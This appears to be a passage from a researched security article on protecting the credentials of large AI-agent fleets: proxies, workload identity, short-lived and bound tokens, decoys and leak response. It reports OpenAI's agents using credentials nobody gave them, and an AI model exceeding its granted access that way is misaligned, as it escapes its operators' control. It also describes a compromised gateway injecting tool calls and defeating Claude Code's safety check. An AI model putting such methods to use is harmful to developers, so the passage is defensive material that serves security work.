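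Programs also have to send their requests to the proxy. Varlock relies on standard settings that a program can ignore. A program that does so gets no credential, but by default it can still send other data anywhere. Infisical's sandbox normally blocks every route except the proxy, including DNS, the system that turns host names into network addresses. On some Linux machines, however, it can't create a private network, so it shows a warning and lets the agent use the machine's ordinary connection.

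GitLab's sandbox for agents, which limits network access but does not inject credentials, has a similar weakness. If the sandbox can't start, the job runs without it and logs a warning. Since GitLab 19.6, administrators can make such jobs fail instead. That is safer for a fleet, since nobody is likely to read a warning in one of thousands of logs.

In June 2026, Docker disclosed two gaps of this kind in Docker Sandboxes. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) explains that the egress allowlist covered web requests but not DNS lookups, so code could get data out by hiding it in the names it looked up. The flaw affected versions from 0.13.0 until the fix in 0.33.0, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026). The other gap involved ICMP, the protocol behind the ping command, which Docker blocked when it created a sandbox's network but did not block again after its background service restarted (OSV,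 *CVE-2026-12539*, 2026). Neither flaw exposed the keys that the proxy held, but code in the sandbox could have used either one to send out source code or a key that a service had returned.

### How Docker's destination check failed

A later flaw in Docker Sandboxes, CVE-2026-136998, did expose the proxy's keys. Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found it and published the details in *CVE-2026-136998* on November 30, 2026, the day Docker released a fix.

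A kit tells Docker's proxy which services the agent uses and which domains should receive each credential. Many kits come from third parties. In version 0.43.0, released on September 15, Docker began asking developers to approve a kit's request and saving the approved domains. But the software never read the saved domains again, according to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026). Before sending a credential, the proxy checked only that the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic, and then took the destination from the current version of the kit. Anyone who controlled the kit could therefore publish an update that sent the credential to their own server.

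Kennedy demonstrated this with a dummy key and a local test server. The original kit listed Anthropic's API as its only destination, and the updated kit listed the test server instead. When Docker next created a sandbox, no prompt appeared, and the proxy sent the dummy key to the test server. Deleting the old sandbox did not cancel the approval. An updated kit could also add its own server to the egress allowlist without a prompt, so the allowlist would not have stopped the theft.

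Varlock's proxy adds credentials only to connections with a publicly trusted certificate, which would have ruled out Kennedy's local server. But an attacker can get such a certificate for any domain they own, so the proxy still has to check the destination against the approved list.

Docker's log made the theft hard to detect because it recorded an allowed connection but not that the proxy had added a key. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises users to upgrade, review their approvals and replace their keys if they find suspicious activity. Users would have to look for it in the provider's usage and billing records, which PCQuest also recommends monitoring. Anyone who ran an updated third-party kit during those 76 days would be safer replacing their keys without waiting for evidence.

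Nobody has reported an attack that used the flaw. Thirteen built-in services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Google, share the faulty code, but Kennedy tested only Anthropic's. Kennedy rates the flaw 6.9 out of 10 on the newer of two standard severity scales, and Docker rates it 5.6. They disagree about whether to count damage to the account behind a stolen key. For a fleet operator, that damage could be most of the loss. Docker also shares stored secrets among all sandboxes on a machine by default, so one malicious kit could steal a key that every other sandbox was using.

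In version 0.55.0, the proxy follows the approved destinations and treats an approval with no destination as missing, according to *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Docker had closed a related gap four weeks earlier in version 0.51.0, where the proxy stopped inserting custom secrets that have no destination host, according to Docker's release notes.

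An operator can reduce this risk by pinning each kit to an exact version, as with packages, and by storing the list of destinations in a place where neither the kit's author nor the agent can change it.

### Many keys in one place

A proxy that serves a whole fleet may hold all of the fleet's keys. LiteLLM's gateway, for example, holds the real keys for model APIs. It gives each user a virtual key that works only at the gateway, then calls the model provider with the real key. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three flaws that together let an ordinary user become an administrator and run code on the server. Obsidian rates the severity of the three together at 9.9 out of 10. These flaws are separate from LiteLLM's October 2026 compromise.

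The first flaw in the gateway let users give a new key permissions that they did not have themselves. The second let them change their own role when they updated their user record. The third was that the gateway did not properly confine the custom code that one of its features runs to check requests. Malicious code in a sandbox could have started the attack with a virtual key that belonged to an ordinary user and had no further restrictions, even though an operator might consider a virtual key safe to put there.

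An attacker who controlled the gateway could take every model provider's key, the database login and the credentials for agents' tools. The gateway encrypted the keys in its database, but the same server held the means to decrypt them. Obsidian reported the flaws on February 19, 2026. LiteLLM's developers patched the most direct route to running code within five days, but the complete fix took until April 25.

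The attacker could also control the agents. Obsidian's researchers made a compromised gateway replace a model's reply with a tool call, and Claude Code ran it on the developer's computer. Claude Code was in auto mode, which automatically checks whether each tool call is safe. That check went through the same gateway, so the researchers altered it too. An attacker who took over any proxy that decrypts traffic between an agent and its model could do the same.

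Defenders of proxies reply that one hardened service is easier to guard than thousands of sandboxes. The earlier example supports this for a large fleet. A key shared by 10,000 runs has a 63% chance of leaking, so moving it to a proxy makes theft less likely as long as the proxy has a less than 63% chance of being breached over the same period. That is an easy standard to meet. For a fleet of 100 runs, the proxy's chance would have to be below 1%.

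The proxy must be much more secure if it also stores keys that the fleet never needed. Suppose it holds the fleet's key and 49 others of equal value that would otherwise have been safe. A breach would then expose 50 keys instead of one. The proxy would reduce the expected loss only if its chance of a breach were below about 1.3% for the fleet of 10,000 runs and 0.02% for the fleet of 100.

The defenders' argument also assumes that the proxy is simple and that sandboxes can't reach its controls. LiteLLM's gateway manages users, runs custom code and starts tool servers, and the flaws were in its user management and custom code. It still lets administrators start programs by design, so Obsidian advises operators to treat an administrator account as access to the whole server. The Wiz scan also found that some operators leave the gateway on the public internet without a proper login. A proxy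 that only checks a destination and adds a header gives an attacker less to exploit, although Docker's flaw was in the destination check.

An operator can avoid collecting so many keys by running a small proxy for each agent. Infisical's local proxy loads only the secrets for one project folder, keeps them in memory and stops when the agent exits. But it runs on the same machine as the agent, so its protection depends on the sandbox between them. Varlock's proxy runs under the same user account as the agent by default. Varlock warns that a determined agent could then get the secrets directly from where they are stored, and recommends adding a sandbox, container or virtual machine.

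A central proxy can also trace misuse of a shared key to a particular run, because it can record which sandbox sent each request. To be useful after a leak, the record must include the destination and whether the proxy added a credential, which Docker's log left out. Infisical's local proxy can record both, but it logs individual requests only if the user turns that on.

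## How can the damage be limited when a credential does leak?

Some credentials will leak even from a carefully run fleet that uses a proxy, but an operator can limit what a stolen credential gives access to, how long it works and where. Under the exposure formulas, exposure is lower when each run has its own short-lived credential. Workload identity lets an operator issue these credentials without storing a key in the sandbox.

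### How a run gets its own credential

With workload identity, the platform that starts a run vouches for it, and an issuer exchanges that assurance for a short-lived credential. Suppose the bug-fixing agent needs test data from Amazon's cloud storage, and its sandbox runs on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers. The official Kubernetes and AWS documentation describes this exchange:

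1. Kubernetes places a signed token in a file in the sandbox. The token identifies the container, the service account it runs under and the service that should receive the token. It lasts an hour by default and never less than 10 minutes, and Kubernetes replaces it once 80% of that time has passed.
2. Amazon's software library sends the token to AWS and names the role (a set of permissions) that the run wants.
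3. AWS checks the signature, the expiry time and the intended recipient. It also checks that the role's trust policy, the list of who may use the role, accepts that service account.
4. AWS returns temporary credentials. They last an hour by default, but the request can ask for anything from 15 minutes up to the role's maximum, which an administrator sets between 1 and 12 hours.

The sandbox never holds a permanent key, but anyone who copies its temporary credentials can still use them. Anyone who copies the Kubernetes token can exchange it for new temporary credentials until the token expires. Amazon's Kubernetes add-on requests a 24-hour token by default, so operators who use it should shorten the token's lifetime.

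Runs with separate credentials can still have the same access. In this exchange, AWS normally checks the service account, so if the whole fleet runs under one account, every run gets the same permissions. The request can include an extra policy that narrows them, for example to one folder, but code in the sandbox writes the request, and hostile code would leave the policy out. To enforce the limit, the operator can make the request from an issuer outside the sandbox and pass in only the narrowed credentials.

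An outside issuer can also supply the GitHub token. The operator registers a GitHub App, an integration with its own identity, and the issuer requests a token from GitHub that covers one repository and permits only code changes and pull requests. These tokens expire after one hour, according to GitHub's documentation.

The issuer signs its requests with the App's private key, which never expires and can produce tokens for everything the App can reach. *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days After Krebs Reported* describes how a contractor for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, put such a key in a public repository. The key gave write access to the agency's entire GitHub organisation, and it still worked two days after a journalist reported the leak.

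An issuer can confirm which job requested a credential, but not whether that job is running malicious code. In a worm attack that Akamai analysed, malicious code took tokens from a build machine's memory and exchanged them for npm publishing credentials through npm's exchange service, so the attackers did not need a stored npm token.

### What short-lived credentials cost

If 10,000 concurrent runs renew one-hour credentials every 48 minutes, the issuer handles about 3.5 requests a second, compared with about 14 for 15-minute credentials renewed every 12 minutes. These averages are modest, but runs that start together also renew together, so the operator has to stagger the renewals or size the issuer for the peaks. If the issuer is down for longer than the credentials last, the whole fleet stops.

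A credential can expire before a long task finishes, as would have happened in the 1% of DeepSeek's sampled sandboxes that lasted over three hours. Renewing the credential lets the task continue, but malicious code in the sandbox can renew it too. The operator should limit each run's total time and refuse renewals after the run ends.

Some services offer only broad, permanent keys. An operator could create one for each run and delete it afterwards, but deletion can take time to take effect. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon describes ten trials in which deleted keys kept working for 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. If an operator deleted such a key at the end of a 17-minute run, the median delay would nearly double the time the key worked.

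Google declined to change this, although its service account keys stopped working within about five seconds of deletion and its newer Gemini keys within about a minute. For services that offer only broad keys, a proxy with strict rules is usually a better choice than creating and deleting keys.

### Credentials that fail elsewhere

An issuer can also tie a token to a cryptographic key, so that the token alone is useless. *RFC 9449* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) defines an internet standard for this, called DPoP. A program creates a private key and a matching public key. When it requests a token, it signs a short statement with the private key, and the issuer ties the token to the public key.

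For each later request, the program signs a new statement containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The service rejects the request if the signature doesn't match the key tied to the token.

The private key is never sent with a request, so a thief who finds the token in a log or in the model's context can't use it. A malicious package may be able to read the private key as well. The operator can prevent that by keeping the key outside the sandbox, but malicious code could still request signatures during the run. It could also save signatures for later use, so the standard lets a service require each signed statement to include a fresh value from the server. These protections work only with services that support the standard, and they don't cover ordinary API keys.

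A simpler restriction is to accept a credential only from the fleet's own network addresses. Token Security's *AI Agents on the Loose* (2026) reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had working database credentials, but the database rejected those credentials because they came from an unapproved source.

An origin rule, which accepts a credential only from approved addresses, doesn't stop malicious code inside a sandbox, because that code sends its requests from one of those addresses. If all the runs share one network gateway, the rule also can't stop one run from using another's credential. DPoP, which binds a token to a private key, can prevent this if each run has its own key that other runs can't access.

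### How quickly thieves use a key

After the October 2026 attack on LiteLLM, Wiz saw the attacker start testing stolen AWS credentials about four and a half hours after the credentials left the victims' systems, Help Net Security reports. A one-hour credential would have expired by then. The attacker also checked whether the credentials could reach AI models on Amazon's Bedrock service. After the March attack on LiteLLM, Wiz saw thieves exploring victims' accounts within 24 hours in some cases, according to Assured Intelligence (2026).

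Thieves who collect keys automatically can be much faster. For CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026), researchers left decoy AWS keys on a server disguised as AI infrastructure. In six cases, somebody used a key 30 to 105 seconds after reading it, often from a different machine. A seventh case took 37 minutes.

Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes a test with 75 decoy AWS keys in private GitHub repositories. The company made the repositories public for between one minute and 12 hours. The earliest use of a key came after six minutes, and most first uses came at around eight.

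The table compares these delays with credential lifetimes. Its figures are based on theft at a random point in a credential's lifetime, so a one-hour credential has 30 minutes left on average when it is stolen.

| Measurement | Delay before first use | Chance that a one-hour credential still works | Chance that a 15-minute credential still works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberDesserts, six fast cases | 30 to 105 seconds | 97% to 99% | 88% to 97% |
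| Codatus, typical case | About 8 minutes | 87% | 47% |
| CyberDesserts, slowest case | 37 minutes | 38% | 0% |
| Wiz, October LiteLLM attack | About 4.5 hours | 0% | 0% |

Short key lifetimes therefore stop thieves who collect keys first and sort through them later, but not those who test each key immediately. Even then, early expiry can limit the damage, because the first use is often only a check that the key works. Of 139 outside uses in the Codatus test, 126 were such checks by a single operation, and only five explored the account behind the key.

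In a case Microsoft described, an attacker's AI agent searched GitHub, found a secret and began taking data from a cloud vault five minutes after starting the search. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can* (2026) adds that some of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of the service, and that it corrected this in about 28 seconds. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) cautions that five minutes was one case, not an average. That time is also measured from the start of the search, so the secret may have been public for much longer.

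Apart from the LiteLLM thefts, these measurements concern keys in public places. A thief might not find a key in a private trace store for months, while a malicious package can use a key as soon as it runs. Public sites also differ. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* reports that decoy keys on GitHub were used 43 times in the first hour, compared with twice on GitLab and not at all in 48 hours on Bitbucket.

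Owners are much slower than thieves to act on a leaked credential. Truffle Security, which makes the TruffleHog scanner, found more than 22,000 working secrets on GitLab and Bitbucket and told users and partners about them. Six months later, 80.9% still worked. The most common attempted fix was to overwrite the file, which leaves the secret in Git's history.

In August 2026, Truffle Security retested 10,616 leaked AWS keys that had worked when it first found them, and 88% still worked (*768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*, 2026). The median age was five years among the 2,903 keys with a readable creation date. Many of these keys probably belong to abandoned experiments, since the median account spent three cents in July. But 768 of the working keys gave full control of a company's account.

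Automation can greatly shorten the time between a leak and revocation. In a demonstration by Truffle Security, a workflow scanned a newly pushed commit, found a GitHub token and revoked it within 12 seconds. This works only for secrets that the scanner recognises, in places it scans. Expiry doesn't depend on detection, so it also limits the damage from leaks that nobody discovers.

### Noticing the theft

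Alerts for failed logins don't catch a thief who signs in with a valid credential. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* describes a campaign in which more than 151,000 password guesses all failed. The same attackers used four stolen application credentials to sign in more than 200 times in under four minutes.

An operator can spot misuse of a leaked credential more easily if each credential identifies its run in the service's access records. AWS records a session name with each use of temporary credentials, and the issuer can set that name to the run's number. The issuer has to choose the name because code in the sandbox could supply a false one. The operator can use its own list of which run received which credential to look for requests that don't fit the run, such as one to a repository the run wasn't working on or one that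 arrives after the run has ended.

Use of a credential from an unexpected network address is another strong sign that it has leaked, and Hugging Face added alerts for this after the July attack. These alerts may come too late to prevent the first misuse. CyberDesserts notes that AWS typically delivers its access records 5 to 15 minutes after a request, and all six of the fast thieves had tested their keys by then.

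Decoy credentials can give a faster warning. A decoy looks like a working key but gives access to nothing of value, and it alerts its owner when anyone tries it. *Breach detection at scale with AWS honey tokens* (Bourke and Grzelak, 2018) described how to generate AWS decoys and store them on many workstations. In CyberDesserts' first case, the alert went out 48 seconds after the thief read the key.

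A fleet operator could put a decoy key in each sandbox's default AWS credentials file and deliver the real credentials another way. If each sandbox has a different decoy, an alert that someone has used one shows which run leaked it. Sharing one decoy across all sandboxes built from the same image is less work, but an alert then identifies only the image.

GitGuardian sells decoy credentials for developers' machines. Help Net Security's *How security teams are getting credential visibility into developer endpoints* (2026) repeats the company's claim that these decoys raise an alert before a thief uses a real one. That is true only if the thief tries a decoy before the real keys. Truffle Security also warns that some scanners can recognise AWS decoys and avoid them.

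An agent may also try the decoy credential while looking for a way to finish its task. The alert would then be a false alarm about theft, but the operator would learn that the agent was using credentials nobody had given it, as OpenAI's agents did.

Decoys may work particularly well against attacking agents, which try almost everything they find. Microsoft studied ARTEX, the attack framework behind the five-minute theft, and found that decoys and similar traps detected attacks accurately and reduced attack traffic, according to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* (2026). Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that future frameworks may be quieter.

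### Access that survives a new key

Revoking a stolen key doesn't undo what the thief did with it. An attack on GitHub that began on November 10, 2026, which Aikido named wfx-loot, shows how a thief can turn a stolen credential into lasting access.

In the attack described in Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos*, the attacker already had thousands of users' GitHub tokens. StepSecurity told Cybernews that GitHub had issued some of them to an app run by the hosting company Fly.io. The attacker first opened a harmless pull request to check that a token could write to a repository, then added a script to the repository's automated jobs. The script collected the jobs' secrets and cloud credentials. Within about a minute, the attacker reversed the change, then deleted the job's logs.

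Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) summarises Aikido's account of what the script did next. It used the stolen credentials to get into victims' cloud accounts, where it tried to create new access in three ways:

- It created long-lived AWS access keys.
- It changed the trust policy of an AWS role so that any AWS account could use the role.
- It told Azure to accept sign-ins from the compromised repository's automated jobs.

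Replacing every stolen key would not remove any of this access. The new AWS keys are separate credentials. The other two changes alter the list of who may request a temporary credential, so they don't involve a stored secret. The attacker added an untrustworthy job to that list and then used workload identity as designed.

Aikido found that the campaign had opened test pull requests in 61,764 repositories from 4,837 compromised accounts. *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026), a Russian news report, cites SafeDep, a security company, as separately finding malicious changes in 8,093 repositories. Aikido first confirmed that the script had run in just over 1,800 repositories, then raised the figure to about 1,970. These counts cover public repositories, and none measures how many cloud accounts the script changed.

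Some attackers prepare for stolen credentials to be revoked. In the ConnectWise campaign, they added new application secrets that would not expire until 2028. Help Net Security reports that, after the theft from users of Microsoft's agent-framework, StepSecurity warned that replacing stored secrets would not cancel identity tokens that cloud services had already issued.

### The order of response

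An operator who suspects a leak should first stop new runs, since each new sandbox might install the same malicious package. The issuer should also stop issuing credentials to the affected fleet. Otherwise, a compromised run could replace its credentials as fast as the operator revoked them. The operator can then copy the suspect sandboxes' disks as evidence and shut the sandboxes down.

A leaked credential should normally be revoked immediately, but some Shai-Hulud variants, such as the one in Tensorlake's SDK, leave a program running that watches the stolen GitHub token and can wipe the home folder when the token is revoked. In a disposable sandbox, the wipe would mainly destroy evidence, and shutting the sandbox down stops the program. The risk is greater on a developer's workstation or the machine that launches the fleet. Mishcon de Reya advises removing the program before revoking the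 token, and using a machine known to be clean to replace credentials.

A long search for the malware gives the thief more time to use the token. Switching the machine off is usually quicker. Staff can then revoke the token from another machine and examine the disk without starting the infected one.

The operator should revoke every credential that the suspect sandboxes could read, including any that came with the repository. AWS administrators can't delete temporary credentials, but they can block every session of a role that began before a chosen time. If the whole fleet uses one role, this also cuts off healthy runs. Administrators can also block a single session by name, which is another reason to include the run's number in that name.

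Failing to replace one leaked credential can let the attacker return. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026) reports that an attacker used stolen Microsoft build secrets to publish malicious packages in May 2026. Microsoft apparently never replaced those secrets, and the same attacker seems to have used them again to compromise 73 repositories.

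An operator also can't rely on a cloud provider to contain the leak. In the Codatus test, AWS took 4.5 to 9 hours to restrict the exposed keys. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* notes that the restrictions still permit many damaging actions.

Next, the operator traces what the thief did, from the earliest possible exposure until the credential stopped working. Leon recommends allowing 30 minutes for a deleted Google API key to stop working, and cites an earlier finding that a deleted AWS key worked for another four seconds, long enough for an attacker to create new credentials with it. The search should therefore cover new keys, accounts and permissions, as well as changes to trust policies and to the list of jobs that may sign in to Azure. Comparing these settings with a saved copy is safer than relying on logs, because the wfx-loot attacker deleted logs.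 Often the only trace left in a repository was a missing number in the list of past jobs.

The operator then rebuilds the images from a clean base and clears the package mirror and shared caches. The operator should not put new credentials in the old images, since a malicious startup file could steal them too. After the rebuild, the operator can restart the fleet with a small batch of runs, each with its own credential and a new decoy. If the malware is still in the image, a first batch of 100 runs exposes 100 new credentials, while restarting all 10,000 runs at once would expose 10,000.
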